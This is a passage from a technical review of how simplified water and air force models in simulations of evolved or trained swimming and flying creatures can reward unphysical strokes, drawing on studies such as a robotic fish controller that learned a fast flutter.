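The gain shrinks as the hull speeds up, because its motion slows the paddle's push through the water and speeds up its return. For a hull moving at a steady speed $V$, the net impulse from the paddle becomes

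$$J=BL\left[u_1-u_2-4V-V^2\left(\frac1{u_2}-\frac1{u_1}\right)\right].$$

With the same numbers, this reaches zero at 1/6 m/s. If the hull also has a quadratic drag coefficient of 5 kg/m, its speed levels off at about 0.15 m/s.

| Inertia and timing | Linear drag | Quadratic drag |
|---|---|---|
| No inertia, any timing | No lasting propulsion | No lasting propulsion |
| Heavy hull, equal speeds both ways | No lasting propulsion | No lasting propulsion |
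| Heavy hull, fast push and slow return | No lasting propulsion | Initial net impulse $BL(u_1-u_2)$ per cycle |

These results assume constant coefficients and the same type of drag on the hull and paddle. The dense hinged swimmer can travel under linear drag because its drag changes with its shape.

### When the thrust is real

The 10-centimetre paddle would also produce thrust in real water. Its Reynolds number is about 100,000 on the push and 25,000 on the return, and drag on a flat plate moving broadside is close to quadratic at both speeds. The fast push therefore gives the water more momentum than the slow return gives it in the opposite direction.

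At the scale of a bacterium, the same formula would greatly underestimate drag. For a sphere with a radius of 1 micrometre moving at 10 micrometres per second, the quadratic law with $C_d=1$ gives about a millionth of the true viscous drag. The simulated swimmer would coast much too far because the law leaves out viscosity. Making the whole boat 100,000 times smaller reduces its mass with the cube of its length and its drag coefficient $B$ with the square, so it would coast the same number of body lengths as the full-sized boat, and the fast-slow stroke would work just as well. A real swimmer of that size stops almost instantly and its drag is linear, so the stroke would produce no net movement.

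A search for strokes for a microscopic robot could therefore select a fast push and slow return that scored well only because the drag law was wrong. This exploit is hypothetical. Using linear drag at the scale of a fish is the opposite mistake, because a paddle of fixed shape then gains nothing by pushing fast and returning slowly. Sims's linear drag rule had this fault.

### A triangle and a jet in two kinds of water

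Johnson, Philippides and Husbands (2019), in *Simulating soft-bodied swimmers with particle-based physics*, tested two back-and-forth swimmers in a drag model and in a fluid made of moving particles. They argued that models of virtual creatures' bodies had improved greatly since Sims's work, while the fluid models had hardly changed. They designed both swimmers by hand and ran no search, so the experiment cannot show an exploit, but it does show what a search in either fluid could have found.

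Their drag model computes a force along each face of the body and another perpendicular to it:

$$F_T=-\lambda_T\,v_T|v_T|,\qquad F_N=-\lambda_N\,v_N|v_N|,\qquad \lambda=\tfrac12\rho Cl.$$

Here $l$ is the length of the face and $C$ is a coefficient for its shape. The simulation is two-dimensional, so faces have length but no area. The perpendicular coefficient is ten times the lengthwise one. Unlike Sims's rule, this one includes lengthwise drag, and it makes both forces quadratic. Johnson and colleagues took it from Sfakiotakis and Tsakiris, who intended it for long, slender animals at high Reynolds number, so a triangle is outside its proper range.

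The triangular swimmer has sides 2 metres long. Each side consists of two rigid plates that slide over each other, so the body can change size without opening a gap. The left and right sides lengthen and shorten as sine waves, and the back side is a passive spring. Sensors at the rear corners detect a chemical and shift the timing of the two active sides, which steers the swimmer towards the source or away from it. The sides oscillate at 14.32 Hz. (The printed formula uses an angle of $90t$ in degrees, which would give only a quarter of a cycle per second. The stated frequency matches 90 radians per second.)

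The jet-propelled swimmer has three rigid, wedge-shaped bodies, each 3 metres long, joined by hinges at the front. They form two chambers open at the back. Closing the chambers squeezes water out behind the swimmer, and opening and closing only one makes it turn.

For the particle fluid, they used LiquidFun, a free two-dimensional physics library from Google in which discs of fluid push each other apart when they overlap. They filled a tank with these discs and also built a version that needs less computation, the particle cloud, which follows the swimmer and contains only the fluid near it.

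| Conditions | Triangle moving straight ahead | Triangle turning | Jet-propelled swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag model, equal stroke timing | No travel | Yes | No travel |
| Particle tank, 14.32 Hz for the triangle | Travels | Yes, fastest | Travels and steers |
| Particle tank, 1 Hz | No travel | Not reported | Not reported |
| Particle cloud | Travels | Yes | Performs poorly |
| No fluid | No travel | Yes, slowest | Not reported |

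Both swimmers failed to travel under drag because their sine-wave strokes open and close at matching speeds. Johnson and colleagues explain that the forces from the two halves of the stroke cancel, and that either swimmer could travel if one half were faster. This is the paddle calculation with $u_1=u_2$. The cancellation need not be exact for the triangle, because it has mass and its drag changes with its shape, the two properties that let the dense hinged swimmer move. Johnson and colleagues treat the drag coefficients as arbitrary on the grounds that they only scale the forces, but scaling the drag also changes its size relative to the body's inertia, so other coefficients might have given a slow drift.

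The triangle could turn in every condition because its two active sides can move out of step. With a quarter-cycle delay between them, the triangle goes through a loop of shapes that looks different in reverse. The body turns one way while its sides are short, then slightly less far the other way while they are long. This works even without fluid, just as a falling cat can turn over with nothing to push against, but the triangle turned faster in the particle tank.

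The triangle could not move forward without the particles. At 14.32 Hz, the fluid behind it had more energy than the fluid at its sides. At 1 Hz, the energy was spread fairly evenly around the body, and the triangle did not move forward.

A search under this drag model would have rejected both sine-wave swimmers, although both could travel in the tank. The model would have scored them too low, making the gap between working model and reference, $g=W-R$, negative. The search would have had to find a stroke with unequal timing, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that this constraint could leave evolution with fewer routes to efficient swimming.

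### How good is the particle tank as a reference?

The particle fluid moves, but it is not necessarily an accurate model of water. Johnson and colleagues chose the particle size by trial and error and judged the realism only by eye. The particles are 25 centimetres across, so only eight fit along one side of the triangle. The simulation leaves out any vortex smaller than a particle.

Some particles gain so much energy that they pass through the swimmer's plates. They usually escape from inside the body, where the contracting sides have squeezed them. This could add a small push that no real swimmer would receive. Without gravity to press them together, the particles also form a very compressible fluid. To raise the pressure enough for swimming, the tank needed two overlapping groups of particles, squeezed into about half their original area.

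The triangle is also far denser than the particle fluid. Its parts weigh about 4.5 kilograms and enclose 1.7 square metres, which gives roughly 500 times the stated density of a particle, or about 250 times if the second group doubles the density of the fluid. A fish is about as dense as water, so in this respect the triangle is closer to a bird in air. The drag model used a fluid density of 1 instead of the particles' 0.005. The comparison can therefore show that the two models allow different kinds of motion, but it is little help in judging how fast either swimmer should go.

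Johnson and colleagues compare the difference between 14.32 Hz and 1 Hz with Purcell's point that reciprocal swimming works only at higher Reynolds numbers. But they explain in their supplement that they left out viscosity, which is an optional step in LiquidFun, so a slower stroke did not lower the Reynolds number in the usual way. Compressibility could explain the difference instead. At the higher frequency, particles may not have had time to return before the next stroke, whereas real water is almost incompressible at ordinary swimming speeds.

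The triangle's stroke may not have been reciprocal. Its passive back side is heavily damped and has a natural frequency of 10 Hz. A simple oscillator with these properties lags about 11 degrees behind a 1 Hz drive but about 110 degrees behind a 14.32 Hz drive. If the back side responded this way, it widened and narrowed out of step with the other two at the higher frequency, and the body behaved more like a flexible filament than a scallop. The jet-propelled swimmer is better evidence about reciprocal strokes, because a controller kept its hinges close to their set angles and both chambers opened and closed together.

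The particle cloud's boundary follows the swimmer and pushes stray particles back inside, which can create a current in the direction of travel. The current carries the swimmer forward, the boundary follows, and the current grows. To oppose it, Johnson and colleagues deleted one random particle at every step and added a new one ahead of the swimmer. This made swimming harder in general, but it also bent many paths towards the axes and diagonals of the grid. The jet-propelled swimmer was affected more, because its chambers did not always fill at the cloud's lower pressure. The cloud ran about 16 times faster than the tank, which is a large advantage for a search, but the search could also produce swimmers that exploit the current. The tank's results are more trustworthy because the tank does not move with the swimmer.

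Simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations give better evidence that moving water can make a reciprocal stroke work. *Transition in swimming direction in a model self-propelled inertial swimmer* (Dombrowski, Jones and colleagues, 2018) simulated two unequal spheres, as dense as the fluid, that move together and apart as the distance between them follows a sine wave. A model with a fixed drag coefficient for each sphere would predict no net travel at any Reynolds number, because the second half of the stroke mirrors the first. In the simulated fluid, the pair made no net progress at a Reynolds number of zero but swam with the small sphere in front as soon as the number rose above zero. The pair swam fastest at about 2, stopped at about 20, and swam with the large sphere in front above that.

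An oscillating sphere creates a slow average current, called steady streaming, in addition to the fluid's back-and-forth motion. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this current reversed direction at the same Reynolds number as the swimmer did. A drag formula doesn't include this current, and even a more detailed model can omit it. *Reciprocal swimming at intermediate Reynolds number* (Derr, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier analysis by Felderhof that included added mass but not steady streaming. That analysis predicted motion only towards the small sphere, so it could get the swimmer's direction wrong above a Reynolds number of about 20.

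## Swimmers in water that never moves

A drag formula leaves out steady streaming because it assumes that the body never sets the water moving. The simulations of Sims's blocks and Ventrella's bars share this one-way coupling, as do both of MuJoCo's fluid models. They can compute the wrong forces for any stroke that would meet moving water in a real fluid, even if every drag coefficient is right.

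### The missing half of the momentum account

A real swimmer that produces 10 newtons of thrust for ten seconds gains 100 kg·m/s of forward momentum. The water gains the same amount backward, perhaps as 71 kilograms moving at 1.4 m/s. In a simulation with one-way coupling, the swimmer still gains 100 kg·m/s, but the water doesn't move.

The swimmers' scores are wrong because the simulator leaves out the force that moving water would later exert on the same fin during its next stroke, on a fin further back or on the next fish in a school. Simply recording the momentum given to the water would not change any score.

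As under Sims's rule, still water never adds energy, but a swimmer can produce thrust using too little energy. Checking for free energy will not reveal this fault.

### Plates in a row

A simple estimate, invented for illustration, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine clamped in place in water pushes flat plates backwards, one behind another, through the same column of water. Each plate has an area of 0.01 m² and a drag coefficient of 2. The machine must produce 10 newtons of thrust, and the estimate ignores the energy needed to bring the plates back.

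The drag law gives each plate a force of $\tfrac12\rho C_dAv^2=10v^2$ newtons, with $v$ in metres per second. One plate must therefore move at 1 m/s, which takes 10 watts. If $n$ plates share the work, each needs to supply only $10/n$ newtons and can move more slowly:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\ \text{m/s},\qquad P=\frac{10}{\sqrt n}\ \text{W}.$$

The power falls towards zero as the number of plates grows, because the model gives every plate fresh, still water.

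For comparison, an ideal propeller can be treated as a thin disc that pushes water steadily and wastes nothing on swirl or friction. If water passes through the disc at speed $w$, it ends up moving at $2w$ behind it. The disc handles $\rho Aw$ kilograms of water per second, so its thrust is $T=2\rho Aw^2$. Its power is $Tw$, or

$$P_{\min}=\frac{T^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2\rho A}}\approx7.1\ \text{W}$$

for 10 newtons and an area of 0.01 m². The drag model matches this with two plates and goes below it with three. In general it beats the ideal disc when $nC_d$ exceeds 4. A drag coefficient of 2 suits a long strip, while a square plate has one of about 1.2 and would need four plates.

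The error is smaller for a machine moving forward, because it keeps reaching new water. The last column gives the power for the same 10 newtons when the machine travels at 1 m/s.

| | Plate speed through the water | Power when held still | Power at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag model, 1 plate | 1.00 m/s | 10.0 W | 20.0 W |
| Drag model, 2 plates | 0.71 m/s | 7.1 W | 17.1 W |
| Drag model, 8 plates | 0.35 m/s | 3.5 W | 13.5 W |
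| Ideal steady disc | – | 7.1 W | 13.7 W |

At 1 m/s, a swimmer in the drag model needs eight plates to use less power than the disc. However many plates it has, it needs at least 10 watts, the thrust multiplied by the forward speed. That minimum falls to zero when the swimmer has no forward speed, so one-way models should be least reliable for swimmers that hover, start from rest or turn on the spot.

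The ideal figure is a minimum only for a steady disc. Plates that start and stop shed vortices and may move more water than a disc of the same area, and a long row of plates can draw in water from the sides, so two plates is not an exact limit. But the drag model would still give 3.5 watts if the eight plates were only a millimetre apart, although at that spacing they would act almost like a single thick plate.

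A search that can add limbs might exploit the unmoving water by growing many fins in a line. If the search can change only how a fixed body moves, it can instead make one fin sweep through the same water again and again.

### MuJoCo's box and ellipsoid

MuJoCo's developers describe its two fluid models as "sufficient for simulating behaviors such as flying and swimming". They differ in what they include.

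| | Box model | Ellipsoid model |
|---|---|---|
| Drag on the area facing the flow | Fixed coefficient | Adjustable "blunt" coefficient |
| Drag on the rest of the surface | None | Adjustable "slender" coefficient |
| Resistance to rotation | Fixed coefficient | Adjustable |
| Lift on a surface at an angle (Kutta lift) | No separate term | Adjustable |
| Sideways force on a spinning body (Magnus lift) | None | Adjustable |
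| Added mass | None | Included, not adjustable |
| Slow-flow resistance | That of an equivalent sphere | That of an equivalent sphere |
| Motion of the fluid itself | None | None |

The box model does not use a body's visible shape. It calculates the box from the body's mass $M$ and its moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to rotate about each axis:

$$r_x=\sqrt{\frac{3}{2M}\left(I_{yy}+I_{zz}-I_{xx}\right)}.$$

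For a solid block of uniform density, this gives the true half-width. But if a designer keeps a fin's outline and total mass and moves all the mass halfway towards the centre, the moments of inertia fall to a quarter, which halves the box in every direction. Drag falls to a quarter and resistance to rotation to one thirty-second, although the fin would displace the same water. A search over body designs could exploit this by moving ballast. No one seems to have reported a case, and it can't happen when the body's design is fixed.

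The ellipsoid model generalizes a model of falling cards, and its developers wanted to use it for insect flight, including a simulated fruit fly. Its slender term adds something like the skin friction that Sims left out. For a very thin plate in fast flow, the ratio of broadside to edge-on drag is the blunt coefficient divided by the slender one, or 2 at the default values of 0.5 and 0.25. For the flipper discussed earlier, friction alone would have allowed a ratio of about 140. With the default settings, a thin paddle therefore gains less than it should by returning edge-on.

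The developers acknowledge other limits. The drag coefficient generally falls as the Reynolds number rises, and a single reference area may not account for skin drag on slender or very irregular bodies.

Researchers do not seem to have published a case in which a swimmer trained in either model lost its advantage when they reran its gait in a better fluid or real water. One reason is that much of the work uses only one fluid. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (2022) describes a standard benchmark for learning algorithms, in which a flat creature made of three sticks must swim as fast as possible. The benchmark scores the speed of the creature's front joint instead of its centre of mass, which could reward a little extra reaching. Over a whole run, though, the distances travelled by the joint and the centre of mass cannot differ by more than about a body length.

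In another study, controllers failed to learn instead of getting high scores from bad physics. *SWIM* (2026), which trains simulated humans to swim, reports success rates below 10% with MuJoCo's box model after 10 million samples and attributes them to the model's lack of a moving boundary between water and air. Success rates were also below 10% in highly accurate simulators, and a high-resolution particle simulation was too slow for practical training.

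### A robotic fish that learned to flutter

The closest thing to a documented exploit involves a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends its tail by pulling on two tendons. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained the fish's controller to reach targets in MuJoCo's ellipsoid fluid model. They fitted the model to recordings of the real fish swimming with tail beats of 1 to 4 Hz.

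A controller that could command the motor angle freely settled on a small, very fast flutter. Maloney and colleagues explain this with the peak speed of a tail that swings with amplitude $a$ and frequency $f$:

$$v=2\pi fa,\qquad F_{\text{thrust}}\propto v^2.$$

A 10-centimetre swing at 1 Hz and a 1-centimetre swing at 10 Hz both reach a peak speed of 0.63 m/s, so this rule gives them the same thrust. But the fast tail passes through the same two centimetres of water twenty times a second, and the model treats that water as still on every pass.

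Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the controller reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency. Smoothing the commands helped only partly. When the simulated fish swam forward, 93% of the power in its tail velocity was below 4 Hz, compared with 68% when its gait reversed and 44% with the free controller.

The researchers therefore restricted the controller to setting the frequency, amplitude and a few other properties of a smooth wave, and they capped the frequency at the highest covered by the recordings. In simulation, this put 97% of the power below 4 Hz.

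Maloney and colleagues say that the free controller "exploited" the flutter, but they never tried it on the real fish. They acknowledge that it might work, but that they can't assess it from their measurements. Lighthill's elongated-body theory, a classical model of fish swimming, also makes thrust grow with the square of the tail's sideways speed, so it doesn't rule out a fast flutter. But the theory doesn't simulate a moving wake, so it can't settle whether the flutter would work.

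A failed test on the robot might not settle the question either, because the simulated motor was almost massless and responded instantly, while the real one was heavy, weak and slow. If the real fish could not flutter, the cause might be the motor model instead of the water model. Measuring the real tail's thrust in both motions, with a motor strong enough for each, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the flutter is a likely but unconfirmed exploit.

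### Gaits optimized in water that moves

Researchers can also optimize swimmers in simulated water that moves in response to the body. In *Articulated swimming creatures* (2011), Tan, Gu and colleagues optimized the gaits of jointed models of a clownfish, an eel, a sea turtle, a manta ray, a frog and an invented creature. At each step, their program solved equations that kept the water from compressing and made the water and the body accelerate together where they touched.

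Because the water cannot compress, a limb that pushes on it also moves water elsewhere. One limb can therefore affect another through pressure before any wake reaches it. A drag formula leaves out both this effect and the wake.

The optimizer chose a repeating motion for each joint, favouring straight swimming within an energy budget. The creatures learned turns separately and combined them with forward swimming to follow a path. Tan and colleagues report that the simulated gaits of the five real species matched the animals' own well.

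*Articulated Swimming Creatures* (2011), a page of reading notes by students at the University of British Columbia, reports that each joint followed a sine wave and that the optimizer was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of changes tend to help. The vortex trails behind the fish and the eel agreed with laboratory data, but there were no comparable data for the other animals, so most of the evaluation relied on how the motion looked. One of the students did not find it very realistic.

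Tan and colleagues also ran their creatures in a much simpler fluid for comparison. Such a comparison is useful for finding exploits if each gait optimized in the simple fluid is then run unchanged in the moving one. Optimizing separately in each fluid shows whether the best gaits differ, but not how much speed a gait from the simple fluid loses in the moving one. In either case, looking natural is weak evidence that a gait isn't an exploit, since Sims's watersnakes also looked natural.

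Two-way coupling does not guarantee that momentum is conserved. A program that moves a body by imposing positions on it may give the body an outside push that neither muscles nor water supplied. *Learning to control free form soft swimmers* drives its swimmers only with internal forces to avoid "unphysical momentum injection". An earlier project, *Fluid Simulation with Articulated Bodies*, started from given motions, including human crawl and butterfly strokes, and calculated the joint forces and torques needed to follow them.

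### When still water is good enough

A one-way model can be accurate for a single animal swimming steadily. In *Mechanisms underlying rhythmic locomotion*, Chen, Friesen and Iwasaki (2011) modelled a swimming leech as a chain of rigid links and fitted the drag and added-mass coefficients to measurements of real leeches. Drag-like forces dominated, and a simple function of the body's velocity relative to the water captured most of the fluid's effect. This kind of model suits a leech because its body is long and slender. The drag model that Johnson and colleagues borrowed also suits slender animals, but not the more sophisticated ways fish swim.

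Even so, a fitted model can work for a robotic fish. In *Simple Models, Real Swimming*, Michelis, Obayashi and colleagues (2026) fitted the five coefficients of MuJoCo's ellipsoid model to two recordings of a 57-centimetre robot, with tail beats of 0.60 and 1.19 Hz. The fitted model predicted the robot's speed in eight further recordings at other frequencies with an average error of 0.019 m/s, compared with 0.134 m/s for elongated-body theory fitted to the same two recordings. When they refitted that theory to the eight test recordings, its error was still 0.027 m/s.

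The simulation ran about 15 times faster than real time on a desktop computer. Michelis and colleagues contrast this with another group's project, which trained a swimming controller in under an hour in a fast learned model but then needed 16 days to refine it in a two-dimensional flow simulation. A slower simulator may need calibration too. *Learning Agile Swimming* (2024) used a simulator that calculated the fluid's motion, but still had to adjust the simulated fish's density and model its motors before the controller transferred to a robot.

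Maloney and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a controller trained in still water can work in a pool. They ran their frequency-limited controller on the real fish without retraining it. In 22 undisturbed trials, the fish came within 5 centimetres of the target 11 times and within 20 centimetres 13 times. It also came within 20 centimetres in seven of eight disturbed trials, including all three in stirred water. The controller was not trained in moving water, but it kept measuring the target's position and correcting its course. Such feedback can make up for a poor force model when the task is to reach a target, but it would help less if the task were to swim as fast or as efficiently as possible.

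A model can fit steady swimming well even when its individual forces are wrong, as the thin-plate ratio for the coefficients in both studies shows.

| | Blunt coefficient | Slender coefficient | Broadside drag ÷ edge-on drag, thin plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo's defaults | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Michelis and colleagues, whole fish | 0.40 | 7.79 | 0.05 |
| Maloney and colleagues, tail | 0.039 | 0.551 | 0.07 |
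| Maloney and colleagues, tail fin | 0.171 | 0.004 | 43 |

A ratio of 0.05 means that a thin plate would meet about twenty times more drag sliding edge-on than moving broadside, whereas a real plate meets more drag broadside. The fitted models can still predict swimming speed because errors in different terms offset each other in the motions used for fitting. For example, Maloney and colleagues found that the fit inflated the tail fin's lift and rotational drag to make up for thrust that really comes from vortices. A search could find a stroke that relies on one wrong coefficient and avoids the others that normally compensate for it.

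The fitting can go wrong in a similar way. Early in their work, Maloney and colleagues found that some combinations of mass distribution and fluid coefficients made the simulated fish swim backwards with a gait that should have driven it forwards. They fixed this by taking the masses from the robot's design files instead of letting the fit compensate for errors in them. Unless the fit gave extra weight to the beginning of each run, the simulated fish also went backwards for its first few strokes from rest, which the robot never did.

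Michelis and colleagues tested only steady cruising against the real robot. Their target-reaching controller succeeded in 93% of trials in simulation, where they allowed tail beats of up to 5 Hz, about four times the higher of the two frequencies used for fitting. They expect that optimizing the robot's shape will require a more expressive fluid model, because they doubt that a stateless one can capture the effects of changing the body. The model's five fitted numbers come from one robot, and a search over shapes would apply them to bodies no one had measured.

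## Flying creatures evolved and trained on strip-by-strip wing forces

A flying creature holds up its weight mostly with lift, which depends on the wing's speed and the angle at which it meets the air. On a flapping wing, both vary from shoulder to tip, so programmers often divide the wing into strips and compute the force on each one separately. This is called the blade-element method.

### One strip of a wing

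At each time step the program goes through four operations:

1. It finds each strip's velocity through the air by combining the body's motion with the flapping.
2. It finds the angle of attack, the angle between the strip and the oncoming air.
3. It reads a lift coefficient and a drag coefficient for that angle from a curve, and multiplies each by $\tfrac12\rho Sv^2$, where $S$ is the strip's area and $v$ its airspeed.
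4. It adds up the forces on all the strips.

The curve normally describes steady flow, so the method is quasi-steady: it ignores what the wing was doing a moment earlier.

Suppose a level wing flies forward at 12 m/s, and one strip, 10 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres from front to back, is moving down at 2 m/s. The air meets the strip from ahead and slightly below, at 12.2 m/s and an angle of 9.5°. Shim and Kim (2006), in *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising*, used the coefficients

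$$C_L=2\pi\,\frac{AR}{AR+2}\,(\alpha+\alpha_0),\qquad C_D=0.1+\frac{C_L^2}{\pi\,AR}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle of attack in radians and $\alpha_0$ is about 4°, so the wing produces some lift even when it meets the air flat. $AR$ is the aspect ratio, the square of the wingspan divided by the wing area. For an aspect ratio of 7, the lift and drag coefficients are 1.15 and 0.16, giving 3.1 newtons of lift and 0.43 newtons of drag. Lift acts at right angles to the oncoming air, so it tilts forward on the downstroke. With drag included, the net force on the strip is 3.1 newtons upward and 0.08 newtons forward.

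Real wings follow the linear lift formula only until the angle is steep enough for the flow to separate from the upper surface. The wing then stalls, losing lift and gaining drag. Doubling the strip's downward speed shows the error that results from leaving stall out of the model. The stalled coefficients in the last column are plausible round numbers, not measurements.

| | Down at 2 m/s | Down at 4 m/s, straight line continued | Down at 4 m/s, stalled |
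|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 9.5° | 18.4° | 18.4° |
| Lift coefficient | 1.15 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| Drag coefficient | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Upward force | 3.1 N | 5.5 N | 3.2 N |
| Forward force | 0.08 N | 1.02 N | −0.46 N |

If the model lets lift keep rising linearly with angle of attack, flapping twice as fast gives twelve times the thrust, whereas with stall included the strip produces net drag. A search using the linear model would therefore tend to favour violent flapping. Shim and Kim avoided this by making lift fall past the stall angle and letting the drag coefficient rise to 2 near 90°.

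### Evolving a flyer

Shim and Kim, at Korea University, evolved wings and their controllers together, much as Sims had done for swimmers. Each creature has a cylindrical body, a small tail and a mirrored pair of wings. A wing is a skeleton of jointed rods with triangles of rigid, weightless film stretched between them, like a bat's wing. The program divides each triangle into patches and applies the strip calculation to each patch. The genes set the length, angle and joint type of every rod, where the wings attach to the body, and how each joint moves. Each joint follows a smooth repeating curve through one to four control points, and all the joints share one wingbeat period.

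The researchers ran separate searches for small, medium and heavy creatures, usually with 400 individuals, for 100 to 500 generations. Early scores varied mostly with how long a creature stayed in the air. The rest of the score gave nearly equal weight to forward speed, steady height, a steady body and low joint torque.

Speed earned nothing beyond a limit, the speed at which flight should take the least power. A flying animal spends power on holding itself up, which gets easier as it goes faster, and on pushing its body through the air, which gets harder. The total is lowest at

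$$V_{mp}=3.02\left(\frac{m^2}{b^2S_b}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $m$ is mass in kilograms, $b$ is half the wingspan in metres and $S_b$ is the body's frontal area in square metres.

The four best small creatures weighed 28 to 49 grams, the four best medium ones 2.2 to 2.8 kilograms, and the four best large ones 15 to 18 kilograms. The largest had a wingspan of 5.8 metres and beat its wings 1.25 times a second. The fastest flapper weighed 42 grams and beat its wings 7 times a second. Some creatures folded their wings on the upstroke. Shim and Kim were disappointed that wing shape hardly differed between the classes, and that the small and medium creatures did not flap faster.

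### Comparing the flyers with birds

The evolved creatures flew at 0.82 to 1.22 times their minimum-power speed. Real birds in Shim and Kim's table range more widely, from 0.70 times for a black vulture to 1.96 for a chaffinch. The creatures match the theory more closely than birds do because the program launched them at their minimum-power speed and stopped rewarding them above it, so we can learn almost nothing about the wing forces from their speeds.

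The Strouhal number is a more independent check, because the score did not mention it. It is

$$\mathrm{St}=\frac{fA}{U},$$

where $f$ is the wingbeat frequency, $A$ the vertical distance the wingtip travels in a stroke and $U$ the forward speed. Many swimming and flying animals cruise at between 0.2 and 0.4, where a flapping foil tends to be most efficient. The evolved creatures ranged from 0.095 to 0.241, and ten of the twelve were below 0.2. Shim and Kim consider this similar to real birds, whose values are also towards the low end.

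The permitted flapping frequencies, 1 to 20 Hz, did not force the creatures' Strouhal numbers to agree with those of animals. One small creature, with a stroke of 0.37 metres and a speed of 5 m/s, could have had any value from 0.07 to 1.5, and it ended up at 0.18. However, the usual explanation for the animals' range involves the timing of vortices, which this model does not include. Shim and Kim attribute the result to their limits on speed, body movement and torque.

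Stall probably helps too. If the wingtip moves as a sine wave, its greatest vertical speed is $\pi fA$, so at a Strouhal number of 0.15 the air meets a level wingtip at up to 25°. Much harder flapping would stall a large part of the wing unless the wing twisted. Any model with a reasonable stall angle might therefore give a low Strouhal number, even if its forces were much too large or too small. For example, if the model doubled every force, a creature could fly with roughly half the wing area and nearly the same stroke, so its Strouhal number would barely change.

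Shim and Kim also knocked the medium creatures off balance. When pushed nose-up or nose-down, all four returned to steady flight, although one did a somersault first. After a sideways roll, one recovered in a wide flat spiral, one spiralled downwards and one crashed. These tests show which creatures can cope with disturbances under the model's forces. To check whether those forces are accurate, someone would have to run the creatures in a flow solver or build them.

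### A flyer without a lift formula

Furukawa, Morinaga and colleagues at Hokkaido University used a simpler model in *Artificial Flying Creature by Flapping* (2010). They divided each wing into small surfaces but gave them only drag. They left out aircraft-style lift because they assumed that a creature lacks the power to fly fast enough for it. But lift matters at ordinary bird speeds; the strip at 12 m/s had seven times as much lift as drag.

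Their creature is a body with two flat plates that swing up and down on hinges. Furukawa and colleagues derive a single condition for it to rise, which is that the wings must move down faster than they move up. This is the same effect that drives a boat with a fast push and a slow return of its paddle. For a plate with drag $Bu^2$ that moves down at $u_1$ and up at $u_2$, while the body hardly moves, the average upward force is

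$$\bar F=B\,\frac{u_1u_2(u_1-u_2)}{u_1+u_2}.$$

The thrust is greatest when the downstroke is about 2.4 times as fast as the upstroke, but is still only 17% of the drag on the downstroke. This thrust is real, but a wing that also used lift could do much better. Like the drag model that ruled out the sine-wave swimmers, this one probably gives good strokes too low a score.

A genetic algorithm with ten individuals tuned only two small neural networks, which set the downstroke speeds of the left and right wings. It scored each creature by the height it reached. The researchers then joined copies of the creature together and reused the same controllers, and the resulting creatures with 8, 12 and 24 wings also flew.

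They checked the model against a finite-element flow simulation of a stationary rectangular object in a steady stream, tilted in steps of 15°. They had to lower the drag coefficient from 2.0 to 1.15 before the pressures matched. The test is useful for setting the coefficient, but it didn't include the repeated stopping and reversing of a flapping wing.

### What the searches found, and what they could have found

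Shim and Kim's search found several ways to score well without flapping efficiently. Because flight time counted heavily, stable gliders did well without moving their wings. This was a fault in the scoring, since a real glider would also stay up for a while. Shim and Kim fixed it by requiring at least one joint to move. Other creatures swung their wings so widely that the wings clapped together. The program halved their scores, but these creatures kept appearing throughout the run.

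They also warn that, without a limit on motor torque, a creature could use "superpower" to fly extraordinarily fast with rapid, dragonfly-like wingbeats. Capping the rewarded speed removed the incentive to do this, and limits on wingbeat frequency also helped prevent it. Unlimited torque is a fault in the muscle model and could cause problems even if the air were modeled perfectly.

The search also seems to have enlarged the wings until it met a limit that the researchers had set from real animals. All four heavy creatures had wing loadings (mass divided by wing area) of 0.52 to 0.53 grams per square centimetre, just above the permitted minimum of 0.5, and three of the four small ones were within 10% of their own minimum. A larger wing makes it easier to stay up, and in the simulation the extra film weighed nothing and could not bend or tear. Without the limit, the search might have produced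 wings that no animal could carry.

Neither group reports a search exploiting the most obvious flaw in these models, which is how they treat disturbed air. Shim and Kim's drag formula includes the average drag from pushing air down in steady flight, but each patch of wing still meets fresh air, and the researchers list interactions between wing segments among the effects they left out. The Hokkaido model also leaves out the drag from pushing air down. As with the row of plates in still water, a search that could choose the number of wings might keep adding them, but Furukawa and colleagues chose the numbers by hand.

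### A fruit fly that follows recorded flights

Another way to limit exploits is to specify where the creature should fly and roughly how it should flap. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly with 67 body parts and trained a neural network to control it. They calculated air forces with MuJoCo's ellipsoid model, which treats each wing as one thin ellipsoid instead of a row of strips.

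They made the simulated wings repeat the recorded strokes of a hovering fruit fly, then adjusted the fluid coefficients until lift roughly balanced the fly's weight over several wingbeats. This doubled both of MuJoCo's default coefficients for straight-line drag and raised the main lift coefficient from 1.0 to 1.7. The larger values also have to make up for vortices and the bending of real wings, which the model leaves out. Because the weight is a single number, many combinations of lift and drag would balance it but give different forces in a turn.

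The controller starts from a fixed wingbeat, again taken from a hovering fly. The network adds corrections to it and can change its frequency within a 10% band centred on 218 beats a second. Training rewarded the network for following the position and orientation of real flies in 216 recorded flights, some with sharp turns and escapes. It also penalized large corrections. The researchers kept the recorded wing angles out of the reward so they could use them for comparison afterwards.

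In 56 test flights, the simulated fly's median error was 0.25 millimetres from its target path and 5° in orientation. Its wing strokes resembled those of real flies, including small differences between the left and right wings in fast turns. Real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 Hz during manoeuvres, while the model changed it by no more than about 10 Hz, roughly the most the band allowed.

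Under this arrangement, the simulated fly has little to gain from a fault in the air model, because flying faster than the recorded fly lowers its score and an unusual stroke requires large corrections. The same protection applied when Vaxenburg and colleagues trained the fly to steer by sight over bumps and through a winding trench, because they froze the flight controller and trained a second network that could only send it steering commands.

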